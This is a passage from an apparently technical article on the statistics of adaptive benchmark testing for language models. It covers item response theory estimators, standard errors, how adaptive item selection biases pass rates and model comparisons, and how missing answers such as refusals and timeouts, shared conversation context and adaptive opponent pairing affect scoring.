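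Highly discriminating items are informative only close to their own difficulty, so they can be almost useless when the current estimate is wrong. Chang and Ying therefore recommend giving less discriminating items early and saving the highly discriminating ones for later. A rule that always maximises information tends to give the highly discriminating items first.

Another difficulty is that the three-parameter model's likelihood can have several peaks. Chang and Ying replace the score equation with a close approximation that has at most one solution, and prove that the resulting estimator converges. All these theorems assume an unlimited supply of items, but real item banks are finite, and ATLAS uses an average of only 30 to 89 items per benchmark. The theory gives good reason to expect such tests to work, but Chang and Ying say that designers need simulations to check how a particular test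 performs.

### Which information to use for error bars

Analysts usually calculate a standard error from either the observed or the expected information. Observed information is the curvature of the log-likelihood for the record that occurred. Expected information is the average curvature over records that might have occurred, so it depends on what the analyst assumes would vary if the evaluation were repeated. If the analyst holds the pattern of blanks fixed across repetitions, the resulting standard error can be badly wrong.

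Kenward and Molenberghs demonstrate this with an example much like a routing test. Each of 1,000 people has two pass-or-fail outcomes, and half succeed on the first. The study records the second outcome for 25% of the people who succeeded and 75% of those who failed. The task is to estimate the chance of a second success after a first. The naive calculation assumes that half of the recorded second outcomes belong to people who succeeded first, when only a quarter do. It gives an information of 1,333 instead of the correct 667, so the naive standard error is about 29% too small. Observed information, calculated without modeling the selection, averaged 672 over 500 simulated datasets.

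The same error appeared in data from a psychiatric drug study, in which patients with serious side effects at the first visit were much less likely to have a recorded last visit. For one estimate, the naive standard error was 0.058 and the correct one was 0.083. Kenward and Molenberghs recommend normally using observed information, partly because calculating the correct expected information requires a model of the selection.

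For a single ability in the two-parameter model with known item parameters, the observed information, which is the safer choice, is easy to compute. It is the sum of a²P(1 − P) over the administered items, whatever the answers were. With a guessing floor, the observed information also depends on which items the AI model passed, so it no longer equals the sum of expected item information. Li and colleagues use that sum for ATLAS's standard error. Chang and Ying's theorem supports a sum of this type for their modified estimator in long tests, but in a short test the sum may differ noticeably from the observed information.

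### Warm's correction and the pull of the prior

Maximum likelihood is also biased, usually outward, away from the difficulties of the administered items. Suppose a model passes 9 of 10 items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is 2.20. Warm's weighted likelihood estimate adds a small correction, J/(2I), to the score equation, where I is the test information and J is the rate at which it changes with ability. With identical items, this is equivalent to adding half a pass and half a failure to the record, and it reduces the estimate to 1.85. The most probable ability under the bell-curve prior is 1.24. Warm's correction removes the leading part of the outward bias, while the prior also pulls the estimate towards the average of earlier models.

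Warm's correction usually moves the estimate by less than the standard error, as Linacre notes in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*. In *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, Linacre (2009) finds that the correction works across the useful range of a test, but that the bias it removes rarely matters in practice. The formula treats the administered items as given, so it does not target any bias that comes from selecting them.

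In the two-item test, Warm's method raises the average estimate for a model of ability 1 from 0.26 to 0.85. But the estimates are much more scattered, and the root-mean-square error rises from 0.86 to 1.46. Someone who needs one sensible number from very few answers may well prefer the more biased estimate. Li and colleagues use both methods. They score the adaptive test by the posterior mean, because Warm's estimate is unstable early in the test, and use Warm's estimate for the whole-bank reference.

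A prior pulls estimates less when the test is more precise. In simulations of adaptive tests that ended at a fixed, high precision, Bock and Mislevy found that the posterior mean rose almost linearly with true ability, with a slope equal to the test's reliability. For a prior with standard deviation 1, reliability is roughly 1/(1 + SE²), where SE is the standard error from the answers alone. A model of true ability 2 would therefore score about 1.98 on average if SE is 0.1, 1.83 if it is 0.3 and 1.60 if it is 0.5. ATLAS reached an SE of 0.1 on its largest benchmark, so the pull there is negligible.

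Even on a long test, the prior can pull the ability estimate strongly if the items are uninformative. Suppose all items have discrimination 1.5. A model that passes 39 of 40 items of difficulty 0 has a maximum likelihood ability of 2.44, and so does one that passes 20 of 40 items of difficulty 2.44. With the prior, their most probable abilities are 1.88 and 2.34. The first model's estimate falls by more than half a unit because the easy items provide little information about how far its ability exceeds their difficulty.

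A report should therefore give each ability score with its estimator, the prior's mean and standard deviation, and the standard error, and say whether that standard error includes the prior. The number of items is not enough, since both models in the last example took 40. With these details, a reader can roughly undo the pull toward the prior mean when the test is reasonably precise. For example, with a prior centred on 0 and a reliability of 0.8, a posterior mean of 1.60 corresponds to an ability of about 2.

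## Why pass rates and comparisons between models go wrong

An evaluator may prefer to report the pass rate instead of an ability estimate because it needs no item parameters, prior or standard-error formula, and it is a reasonable score on a fixed test. NCSBN (2011), the council behind the licensing exams for US nurses, explains that the percentage correct indicates ability on a pencil-and-paper exam because every candidate typically gets the same items. The council's own exam is adaptive and does not use the percentage. The computer chooses items that the candidate should have a 50% chance of answering correctly, and it usually stops once there is 95% confidence that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard.

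Raw scores can mislead even without adaptation. NCME's *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2025) notes that alternate forms of an exam generally differ somewhat in difficulty, so 20 correct answers on one form may not indicate the same achievement as 20 on another. Developers try to minimize these differences, but in an adaptive test the difficulty varies by design, depending on the test-taker's answers.

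### How adaptation compresses pass rates

In the two-item test, where the second item has difficulty 2 after a pass and −2 after a failure, a model of ability 1 passes both items in 19.7% of runs, exactly one in 79.1% and neither in 1.3%. Its expected pass rate is

0.197 × 1 + 0.791 × 0.5 + 0.013 × 0 ≈ 0.59

For a model of ability −1, the chances of passing both items and of failing both swap places, which gives 0.41.

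Now suppose that the bank contains equal numbers of items with difficulties −2, 0 and 2. The bank accuracy of the model of ability 1 is the average of its three chances of passing:

(0.953 + 0.731 + 0.269) / 3 ≈ 0.65

For the model of ability −1 it is 0.35. The true gap between the models is 30 percentage points, but the gap on the adaptive test is 18, because the stronger model's pass rate is too low and the weaker model's is too high. These figures average over every possible run, so the error is not due to chance.

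A longer test with a finer choice of item difficulties brings the two models' pass rates even closer together. Suppose the bank has plenty of equally discriminating items at every difficulty, and the rule always picks the one closest to the current ability estimate. As the estimate approaches a model's true ability, the model's chance of passing the next item approaches 50%. The early items, which may be much too easy or too hard, make up a shrinking share of the test, so both models' pass rates also approach 50%. If the items have a guessing floor of 0.25 and the rule maximises information, both rates approach about 68% instead.

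Real banks compress pass rates less, because the information rule also favors highly discriminating items, some of which are away from the model's level, and because suitable items can run out. Hofmann and colleagues describe what happens to a new model that is better than every model used for calibration. The test soon reaches the items that no earlier model passed, which all have effectively the same maximum difficulty, and it has no harder items to select. The model may then keep passing far more than half of its items. Although the pass rate is a poor score on an adaptive test, a very high one is a useful warning that the bank is too easy.

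### A weaker model with the higher pass rate

Compression leaves the two models in the right order, but adapting between blocks can reverse that order. Suppose every model takes ten items of difficulty 0. Models that pass six or more then take ten items of difficulty 2, and the rest take ten of difficulty −2. All items again have discrimination 1. The binomial distribution gives a model's chance of passing at least six of the first ten items, where P is its chance of passing each one.

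| Step | Ability 1 | Ability −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 | 73.1% | 37.8% |
| Expected passes in the first block | 7.31 | 3.78 |
| Chance of taking the hard block | 89.8% | 13.1% |
| Chance of passing an item of difficulty 2 | 26.9% | 7.6% |
| Chance of passing an item of difficulty −2 | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| Expected passes in the second block | 3.39 | 7.20 |
| Expected pass rate over 20 items | 53.5% | 54.9% |
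| Bank accuracy | 65.1% | 42.4% |

The expected number of passes in the second block is ten times the average of the model's chances of passing a hard item and an easy item, weighted by how often it takes each block. For the stronger model, that is 10 × (0.898 × 0.269 + 0.102 × 0.953) = 3.39.

The weaker model scores 1.4 points higher, although it would pass far fewer of the items in the bank. The stronger model passes about three and a half more items than the weaker one in the first block. In the second block it passes fewer, by a slightly larger margin, because it usually gets the hard items while the weaker model usually gets the easy ones.

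### Why more items do not help

Suppose both blocks are ten times as long, and models need 60 passes to reach the hard block. The stronger model now almost always takes the hard block, so its expected pass rate is about (0.731 + 0.269) / 2, or 50%. The weaker model almost always takes the easy block, so its expected pass rate is about (0.378 + 0.818) / 2, or 60%. The weaker model's lead has grown from 1.4 points to nearly 10, and the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. An evaluator who applied an ordinary significance test to the two pass rates would conclude more often than not that the weaker model was significantly better.

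Extra items reduce the random error in a pass rate, but the error here comes from the mix of items. When items are a random sample from the bank, the expected pass rate equals the model's accuracy on the whole bank at any test length, and more items bring the actual rate closer to it. When Spagliardi and colleagues drew items at random from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark, ranking models by pass rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by estimated ability.

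An adaptive test reaches the right pass rate if it uses the whole bank, since every model has then taken every item. But the purpose of adapting is to use fewer items. In the strictest setting Li and colleagues tried, ATLAS gave models an average of 70 of the 1,045 items in its WinoGrande bank.

### How the rule sets the direction of the error

Matching difficulty to ability makes models' pass rates more similar, but a rule designed to find failures lowers them. Suppose a bank covers two topics equally, and a model passes 90% of the items on one and 50% on the other. Its bank accuracy is 70%. The rule stays on a topic until the model passes an item, then switches to the other topic, so it selects more items from the model's weaker topic. A pass takes an average of 1/0.9 = 1.11 items on the strong topic and 1/0.5 = 2 items on the weak one. Each pair of visits therefore produces two passes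 from an average of 3.11 items, and the long-run pass rate is 64%.

The opposite rule stays on a topic until the model fails. The model then gets an average of ten items on the strong topic and two on the weak one, with one failure on each. Two failures in 12 items give a pass rate of 83%. The same model could therefore score 64%, 70% or 83%, depending on how the software chose the items.

Such a rule also produces different expected pass rates for models with equal bank accuracy. A model that passes 70% of the items on both topics has an expected pass rate of 70% under either rule, so the failure-seeking test makes it look six points better than the model with the uneven record. No fixed adjustment can correct this, because the size of the error depends on both the rule and the model. In this example, averaging the two topics' pass rates with equal weight could recover the bank accuracy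 of 70% if the test is long. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that simply averaging adaptively collected responses can introduce selection bias, which they correct using known selection probabilities.

### Comparing models only on shared items

One remedy is to compare two models only on the items that both received, but this may leave very few items. With ATLAS in its strictest setting, two randomly chosen models shared an average of 11% of their items on HellaSwag (commonsense sentence completion) and 19% on ARC (science questions). Given the average test lengths, that is about five items on HellaSwag and 17 on ARC.

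A larger problem is that the models' own answers help determine which items they share. In the two-item test, two models can share the item of difficulty 2 only if both passed the first item, so any two models that share it must tie on the first item, however much their abilities differ.

The same effect is weaker in the 20-item test. The models of ability 1 and −0.5 both reach the hard block about 12% of the time. Suppose they take the same ten items there, so that they share all 20. The weaker model reaches the hard block only when it does unusually well on the first block. When both models reach it, the weaker one averages 6.4 passes out of ten on the first block instead of its usual 3.8, while the stronger one averages 7.6 instead of 7.3. The gap on the first block shrinks from 35 percentage points to 12.

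Pass rates on the hard block are not distorted, because no later choice depends on the answers to its items. The models still pass 27% and 8% of those items on average. Over all 20 shared items, the expected gap between the models is 16 points, but it would have been 27 points if the evaluator had fixed the same items in advance.

Choosing an item does not change a model's chance of passing it, but the model's answer influences which items it gets later, and so which items it shares with another model. Once the evaluator compares the two models only on the items they share, their earlier answers are no longer a fair sample of what they would do on those items.

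Comparing models on a common set of items fixed in advance avoids this problem. The evaluator could compare all models on the first ten items of the 20-item test, whichever items they received afterwards, and the expected pass rates would be an undistorted 73% and 38%. The ten items that every model answers at the start of TailoredBench could serve the same purpose. However, such a comparison leaves out every answer given after the test began to adapt.

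### Comparing abilities instead

Exams for people solve the problem by converting raw scores to a common scale. In the verbal and quantitative measures of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, a candidate's performance on the first section determines which second section they get. According to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, the raw score is the number of correct answers. Equating then converts it to a scaled score that accounts for the difference in difficulty introduced by the adaptation. A given scaled score is meant to reflect the same level of performance whichever second section the candidate took.

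*An Alternative Method for Scoring Adaptive Tests* (Stocking, 1996) explored equated number-correct scores for adaptive tests in general, because scores based directly on item response theory may be harder for test-takers, score users and regulators to understand.

The 20-item test shows how such a conversion works. Because all its items have the same discrimination, the maximum likelihood estimate of ability depends only on the route and the number of passes. Ten passes give an estimate of 1.00 on the hard route and −1.00 on the easy route. Twelve passes give 1.51 on the hard route and −0.49 on the easy one.

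These numbers restore the correct order of the models. Rounded to whole items, the stronger model would typically pass 10 on the hard route and the weaker model 12 on the easy route. The stronger model therefore has the lower pass rate, 50% against 60%, but the higher estimated ability, 1.00 against −0.49.

An evaluator comparing the models should report the difference in ability with its own standard error. If the two sets of answers are independent, given the models' abilities, and the item parameters are known, this is

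SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two ability estimates, 0.50 and 0.51. The difference of 1.49 therefore has a standard error of 0.72 and an approximate 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.9. This interval excludes zero, even though the models' separate 95% intervals overlap between about 0 and 0.5. Checking whether the separate intervals overlap is thus too strict a test of whether two models differ.

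All the items need to share one calibrated scale, because separate calibrations can differ in their zero and unit. Li and colleagues faced this problem within a single benchmark when they split the HellaSwag bank into 50 subsets to make the calculation manageable. The same earlier models had answered every item, so the researchers could align the subsets by matching the average and spread of those models' performance.

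### Converting ability to bank accuracy

Many readers will find an ability of 1.00 hard to interpret, and may want to know what share of the benchmark the model would pass. The simplest conversion is to average P(pass) over every item in the bank at the estimated ability. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, refine this by using the model's actual answers where they exist. Their performance-IRT (p-IRT) estimator is

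estimated bank accuracy = (passes on administered items + sum of P(pass) over the other items) / number of items in the bank

Suppose the bank has 300 items, 100 at each of the three difficulties. The stronger model took ten items of difficulty 0 and ten of difficulty 2, and passed ten of the 20. At an ability of 1.00, the formula predicts 65.8 passes on the remaining 90 items of difficulty 0, 24.2 on the remaining 90 of difficulty 2, and 95.3 on the 100 of difficulty −2. Adding the ten items it passed gives 195.3 out of 300, or 65%. The same calculation for the weaker model, which passed 12 items on the easy route, gives 43%. Each figure has a standard error of about seven points, mostly because ability is estimated from only 20 answers.

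Using the actual answers doesn't change the total in this example, because with equal discriminations the maximum likelihood estimate makes the expected number of passes on the administered items equal the actual number. When discriminations vary or the evaluator uses a prior, the two conversions can differ, but not by much if the model took only a small part of the bank.

Polo and colleagues developed the p-IRT estimator for small subsets chosen in advance. They prove that if the true item parameters are known and the ability estimate converges on the true ability, p-IRT converges on the best prediction of bank accuracy from the observed answers. The same reasoning applies to adaptive tests such as ATLAS, where Li and colleagues used p-IRT. Chang and Ying's theorems show that the ability estimate does converge for several adaptive designs.

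Another estimator from *tinyBenchmarks*, gp-IRT, is less suitable for adaptive tests. It is a weighted average of p-IRT and a direct estimate from the administered items, such as their pass rate. The weights assume that the direct estimate is approximately unbiased, as it would be for a random sample, and they shift towards it as the number of items grows. On an adaptive test, gp-IRT would therefore include the biased pass rate and give it more weight as the test got longer.

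The evaluator also has to decide which bank to average over. Before calibration, Li and colleagues remove items that more than 95% of models pass and items whose results barely correlate with the total score. Accuracy on the remaining bank can differ from accuracy on the original benchmark, since a strong model would have passed nearly all the easy items they dropped.

Equal steps in ability do not produce equal steps in accuracy either. In the example bank, going from an ability of 0 to 1 raises expected accuracy from 50% to 65%, but going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 89% to 95%. The better score to report therefore depends on whether the reader cares about a model's position on the ability scale or its performance on this bank.

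### What the comparison now depends on

Both repairs rely on the item response model. Of the 300 answers behind the stronger model's estimated accuracy, 280 are predictions. Comparing abilities also requires correct item difficulties, because the two models shared only the first block. If the items in the hard block were easier than their parameters implied, the stronger model would get too much credit for passing them, and the weaker model's score would not change.

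The evaluator also loses item-by-item pairing. When two models answer the same items, the evaluator can compare their answers on each one, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Suppose the models have abilities 1 and 0.5 and the items come from the bank with three difficulties. Testing each model on its own random sample would then require about 58% more items per model than testing both on the same sample to estimate the difference between their pass rates equally precisely.

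A paired comparison also requires no difficulty parameters. The evaluator can look only at the items that exactly one of the two models passed, and count how many each model passed. Suppose one model passed 15 of these items and the other passed 5. If each model were equally likely to be the one that passed each item, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

An adaptive comparison adjusts for difficulty through the item response model instead, so it can remove only the differences that the model's parameters describe. An incorrect answer key on a shared item affects both models, but on an adaptive test it may affect only one. But adaptive selection can also make such items much rarer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in a random set of 100 items and 0.01 in an adaptive set of the same size.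 Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the information rule seldom selects them.

Giving models different sequences of items also makes results harder to reproduce, so Ling and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs of the sequences. Another evaluator can then use the recorded items, answers and parameters to recompute the abilities or repeat the comparison with a different item response model.

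Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when efficiency and accurate rankings matter most, and a fixed subset when comparability between models and simplicity matter more. One of their methods builds the fixed subset one item at a time, adding whichever item most reduces the total standard error across a group of earlier models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, they measured how well each method's ranking of new models correlated with the full benchmark's ranking. With six items, the correlation was 0.91 for the adaptive test and 0.88 for the fixed subset. With 38 items, it was 0.94 and 0.95, so on that benchmark an evaluator who could run 38 items per model could give every model the same items without losing ranking accuracy.

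## When the selection cannot be ignored

An evaluator can leave the selection rule out of an ability estimate only if the rule used nothing about the model beyond the answers that go into the estimate. This condition is easy to break by accident. A developer may start a model on the hard items because it did well on a leaderboard, or a script may delete timed-out tasks before scoring. The harm to the estimate depends on what the analysis left out, and is sometimes surprisingly small.

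### Selection from inside and outside the test

Psychometricians call item selection internal when it depends only on answers from the test itself, and external when it depends on outside information about the test-taker, such as education level. The choice of items adds information about ability beyond the answers only when selection is external.

Suppose again that half of all models have ability −1 and half have ability 1, and that every item has discrimination 1. An evaluator uses leaderboard positions to decide which models take items of difficulty 0 and 2, and gives them to 80% of the stronger models and 20% of the weaker ones. One model that takes these items passes the first and fails the second. This result is 2.1 times as likely at ability 1 as at ability −1, so the answers alone give a 68% probability that the model is a stronger one. But stronger models are also four times as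 likely to be given these items, which raises the probability to 89%. In the two-item adaptive test, 68% is the correct probability for the same answers to the same items.

For a single model with known item parameters, ignoring external selection wastes evidence but does little other harm. The leaderboard does not change the model's chance of passing any given item, so maximum likelihood works as well as it would on a fixed test of the same items. The error in the example comes from the prior, which should have been 80:20 on this route instead of 50:50. A long test would make the prior unimportant.

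Calibration by marginal maximum likelihood is more vulnerable, because testing more people does not help if the analysis treats people from different ability distributions as if they came from one. A simulation with 60,000 test-takers and 100 replications compared two designs that used the same items. In the multistage design, about 7,000 people went on to an easy block, 29,000 to a medium one and 24,000 to a hard one, depending on their performance on a first block. In the targeted design, people were grouped in advance as low, medium or high ability using outside information, and the 20,000 in each group took the corresponding block.

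The simulation included two analyses of each dataset. One treated everyone as a single population. The other used the route as a grouping variable, so each group had its own ability distribution but every shared item had to work the same way in all groups. The table gives the average error in the estimated discriminations.

| Block | Multistage, one population | Multistage, grouped by route | Targeted, one population | Targeted, grouped by route |
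|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.72 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Hard | −0.01 | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

Grouping by route biases the multistage analysis because it uses the first block twice. People on the hard route got there by passing first-block items, so they pass those items more often than other people of the same ability. The grouped analysis counts this as a further difference in ability, so it exaggerates the gaps between groups. In the targeted design, the single-population analysis understates the gaps instead. Adding the route as a precaution can bias the results several times more than wrongly leaving it out.

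Real tests often mix the two kinds of selection. PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, chooses items based on a person's earlier answers, education level and native-speaker status, and gives a non-adaptive test to people who report no experience with computers. A sound calibration includes these background variables and ignores the adaptive routes. An AI evaluation that picks a model's first block of items by parameter count and then adapts to the model's answers should be calibrated the same way, with parameter count as a background variable.

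Whether selection counts as internal also depends on which answers the analyst keeps. Suppose the software uses answers to mathematics items to choose coding items. The analyst can ignore the selection if they analyze both sets of answers together, with separate but correlated abilities for mathematics and coding. If they score only the coding answers, the selection depends on information outside the analysis.

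### Dropped routing answers

The same problem arises when a testing program adds new items. Programs often try them out on people taking the live test, and the answers to established items determine who receives which new item. Jewsbury and Nydick (2026), in *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration*, point out that calibrating the new items in isolation makes the selection non-ignorable, because the analysis leaves out the answers that determined it.

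The half-and-half population shows how large the error can be. Suppose the item of difficulty 2 is new, and only models that passed the item of difficulty 0 receive it. About 21% of them pass, but only 16% of all models would. An analyst who sees only the answers to the new item, and assumes they come from the whole population, would estimate its difficulty as 1.62 instead of 2. Testing more models would not correct this estimate, but including the answers to the first item would.

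Jewsbury and Nydick work at Duolingo, whose English test draws on tens of thousands of items. Recalibrating all of them with each new item would take a lot of computing, and a faulty new item could distort the scale. Their method keeps the established items fixed and estimates a distribution of plausible abilities for each person from their answers to those items. It then draws a set of abilities from these distributions and fits the new item's curve to that set. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

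Because the drawn abilities contain noise, the fitted curve is too flat. If a is the true discrimination, the fitted value is approximately

aρ / √(1 + a²v(1 − ρ²) / 1.702²)

Here v is the variance of ability among the people who received the new item, and ρ is 1 minus the ratio of the average variance of one person's plausible abilities to v. The constant 1.702 comes from approximating the logistic curve by a normal one. With a = 1.5, v = 1 and an average variance of 0.18 per person, the fitted discrimination is about 1.10. The correction inverts the formula to recover 1.5. It calculates v and ρ from the people who received the item, so it allows for the narrower range of ability that adaptive routing tends to produce.

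They tested this on simulated new items, with 1,000 replications per condition. In the main condition, test-takers had answered 25 established items and the new item had a discrimination of 1.5. With 1,000 adaptively routed answers, Method A, a common procedure that treats each person's estimated ability as exact, underestimated the discrimination by about 0.40, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 5% of the time. The corrected method was within 0.04 of the true value, and its intervals contained that value at least 96% of the time.

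Method A did just as badly when the new item went to people at random, so the cause is noise in the ability estimates, not the routing. Every condition kept the routing answers, so the simulation shows that the remedy works but does not measure the harm from dropping them. Routing had its clearest effect on a 2016 correction by Chen and Wang, which was designed for randomly assigned new items. With 1,000 answers, the correction was almost unbiased under random assignment but overestimated discrimination by 0.19 under adaptive assignment. It assumes that errors in the ability estimates average zero at each true ability, and adaptive routing breaks this assumption because it picks people by their estimates. For example, a weaker person who receives a hard item has probably had some lucky passes.

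With only 50 answers, Method A had a mean squared error of 0.34, against 0.99 for the corrected method. The two errors were equal somewhere between 100 and 250 answers. This range matters in practice because Fluid Benchmarking calibrated its items on 102 language models. With a small calibration sample, the corrected method may have a larger error even though it is less biased.

The case is harder when answers to the new items also help choose later items, as can happen when a program starts using items with predicted difficulties. Selection then no longer depends only on the answers to established items. Jewsbury and Nydick propose calibrating each new item using the answers to every other item that influenced the routing, including other new ones.

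### A judge that reads the transcript

A human or language model choosing the next question usually sees the full transcript, while the log used for scoring may contain only passes and failures. Ling and colleagues list one system, AutoJudger, in which an agent selects the items and an item response model estimates ability. Whether the evaluator can ignore the agent's selection depends on what the agent sees besides the scores.

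Suppose a judge follows up a failed item of difficulty 0 with an item of difficulty 2 if the model's reasoning was nearly right. Among failed answers, the reasoning is nearly right 60% of the time for models of ability 1 and 20% of the time for models of ability −1. One model fails the first item, is given the harder one, and fails that too. If the two abilities are equally common, the two failures alone give a 22% probability that the model has ability 1. Including the judge's decision to ask the harder item raises the probability to 46%.

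As with the leaderboard, the omission discards evidence but doesn't necessarily bias the ability estimate from a long test. If the transcript contains information only about the model's general ability, the model's chance of passing the hard item still follows the item response formula. The product of the remaining answer probabilities is a partial likelihood, and the ability estimate that maximizes it can still converge on the true value.

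The bias is much worse if the transcript shows how the model will do on a particular item. A model might misremember a formula in its reasoning, and the judge might then ask a question that requires that formula. Suppose the model has ability 1 and all the available items have difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, so it would pass half of them. If the judge uses such clues to find items that the model fails 80% of the time, the maximum likelihood estimate of its ability approaches −0.39 instead of 1 as the judge asks more questions. Choosing items using only the recorded passes and failures cannot have this effect if local independence holds.

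An adversarial tester looks for such weaknesses on purpose. The result is useful as a list of failures, but it does not estimate ability on the bank's scale. An evaluator who wants both could show the judge only the recorded scores while measuring ability, then let it read the transcripts in a separate round.

### Refusals, timeouts and crashes

A test can also lose answers after it has chosen the items. Suppose the log keeps a proportion r₁ of passes and a smaller proportion r₀ of failures. Among recorded answers, the odds of a pass are then r₁/r₀ times what they should be. In the two-parameter model this is equivalent to raising the model's ability by

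log(r₁/r₀) / a

If every pass is recorded but 60% of failures are missing, an analysis that ignores the missing results overestimates ability by log(1/0.4), or 0.92, when the discrimination is 1. The shift is the same at every ability and difficulty, and a longer test does not reduce it.

In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker (2020) simulated 3,000 people answering 32 items with equal discriminations, removed answers in several ways, and repeated each condition 500 times. They compared three ways of handling the missing answers: ignoring them, scoring them as failures, and using a statistical model in which people differ in their tendency to omit answers. The table shows the error in average ability when 30% of all answers were missing.

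| Missing answers | Gaps ignored | Gaps scored as failures | Tendency to omit modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of passes, 30% of failures | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| 15% of passes, 45% of failures | 0.45 | −0.38 | 0.44 |
| No passes, 60% of failures | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The formula predicts errors of 0, 0.44 and 0.92 for the column where the analysis ignores the gaps, close to the simulated values. The more elaborate model hardly helps when a gap depends on the answer itself. It works when gaps depend only on a person's general tendency to omit answers. In a simulation of that kind it removed the bias, but ignoring the gaps gave an error of only 0.04.

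The data do not show which situation applies. Pohl and Becker found that model fit and the pattern of missing answers looked almost the same whether omissions depended on the answers themselves or on a separate tendency to omit answers. In mathematics results from 2,616 Italian students, where 11.7% of answers were missing, estimated average ability was −0.05 when missing answers were scored as wrong and 0.17 when they were ignored, and the results could not show which estimate was closer to the truth.

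How to treat a language model's missing answer depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the task is to solve a problem within an hour, a timeout is a failure and no data is missing. A crash in the testing software is little evidence about the model unless long attempts crash more often. A refusal may be a pass on a safety benchmark, but on a chemistry benchmark the model may refuse a question it knows how to answer. Scoring that refusal as a failure measures willingness and knowledge together.

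Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated such gaps while testing a fast algorithm for fitting the two-parameter model. Their default simulation had 1,000 language models and 1,000 items. In one test, they removed up to 80% of answers at random, to represent slow connections, rate limits and refusals, and accuracy fell as more answers went missing. In another, they deleted every failure on a random subset of items, to represent questions that trigger safety mechanisms. Their algorithm still ranked the models well and recovered the underlying scores accurately, while mirt, a standard software package, returned no estimates.

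That is encouraging for rankings, but the simulated deletions followed the same rule for every model, whereas one developer's real model may refuse far more often than another's. If 60% of one model's failures disappear and none of another's do, the first gains 0.92 in the comparison, enough to reverse many rankings. Qu and colleagues also simulated gaps in the data that became more common further down the list of models and items. The simulated abilities were unrelated to a model's place in the list, so this does not test adaptive selection.

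In an adaptive test, the software may treat a timeout as a failure and give the model an easier item. If an analyst later deletes the timeout as missing data, the analysis loses the result that led to the easier item, and the choice of that item looks arbitrary. The scoring analysis should keep every result that the selection rule used, coded the same way.

### Questions that share a conversation

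When follow-up questions share a context window, an earlier answer can change the model's chance of passing a later question. The selection may still be ignorable, but a likelihood in which each answer depends only on ability and the item is now wrong, because it leaves out the conversation so far.

One consequence is overstated precision. Suppose a test consists of ten conversations with four questions each, and the model's result on the first question is always repeated on the other three. The log contains 40 answers but only ten independent results. For items with discrimination 1 and an even chance of passing, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.32, but the correct figure is 0.63. An adaptive test that stops at a target precision would therefore stop much too early.

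Shared context can also bias the estimate. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, the interviewer gives feedback after errors. Suppose feedback after a failure adds 1 to the log-odds of passing the next item, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. Suppose also that all items have discrimination 1 and the test always picks the item whose difficulty equals the current estimate. In a long test, the estimate θ̂ settles where half the answers are passes. This requires the chance of a pass after a failure to equal the chance of a failure after a pass:

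1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − θ̂ + 1))) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ − θ̂))

The solution is θ̂ = θ + 0.5, so every model's ability comes out half a unit too high.

In this example, a fixed test would distort comparisons more than the adaptive test does. If all the items have difficulty 0, a model of ability 2 rarely fails, so it receives little feedback and gets an estimate of 2.08. A model of ability −2 receives a lot of feedback and gets −1.19. The gap shrinks from 4 to about 3.3. The adaptive test preserves the gap, but only if feedback helps every model equally, which is unlikely. A model that makes better use of feedback would gain more.

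The simplest remedy is to ask each question in a fresh context. That does not work when the conversation itself is being tested, as in tests of sycophancy. In that case, the evaluator can treat the whole conversation as one item with several possible scores and calibrate it on earlier models that had the same conversation. This loses some information but does not assume that the turns are independent.

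### Choosing opponents instead of items

In many evaluations of language models, a judge decides which of two models gave the better answer to the same prompt. The usual analysis uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one language model beats another equal the difference between their strengths. An adaptive schedule pairs language models of similar strength because comparisons between them are the most informative.

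Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show that the schedule drops out of this likelihood just as item selection does. However, adaptive schedules more often produce records that lead to extreme estimates. When two strong competitors meet, one must win, and beating a strong opponent pushes the winner's estimate very high. The opponent's strength is also estimated from the same few results, whereas an ordinary adaptive test fixes the item's difficulty at its calibrated value.

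The simulations had 100 competitors, each with 20 comparisons, and the true strengths had a standard deviation of 2. They compared random pairing with a Swiss system, which pairs competitors that have similar numbers of wins so far. Each combination of schedule and distribution of strengths ran 1,000 times. Under random pairing, all four methods for stabilising the estimates kept the bias small. Under the Swiss system, all four made strong competitors look too strong and weak ones too weak, and only one gave roughly the right overall spread. That method adds a small fraction of an imaginary win and loss between every pair, which keeps the estimates from drifting too far apart.

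They found the same pattern in examiners' judgements of 150 school essays. One group of examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs and another compared random pairs, each making about 14 judgements per essay. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated strengths, with a combined analysis of about 31 judgements per essay as a benchmark.

| Method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | Combined data |
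|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.60 | no value | 1.52 |
| Default adjustment in common software | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary results, weight 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary results, weight 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

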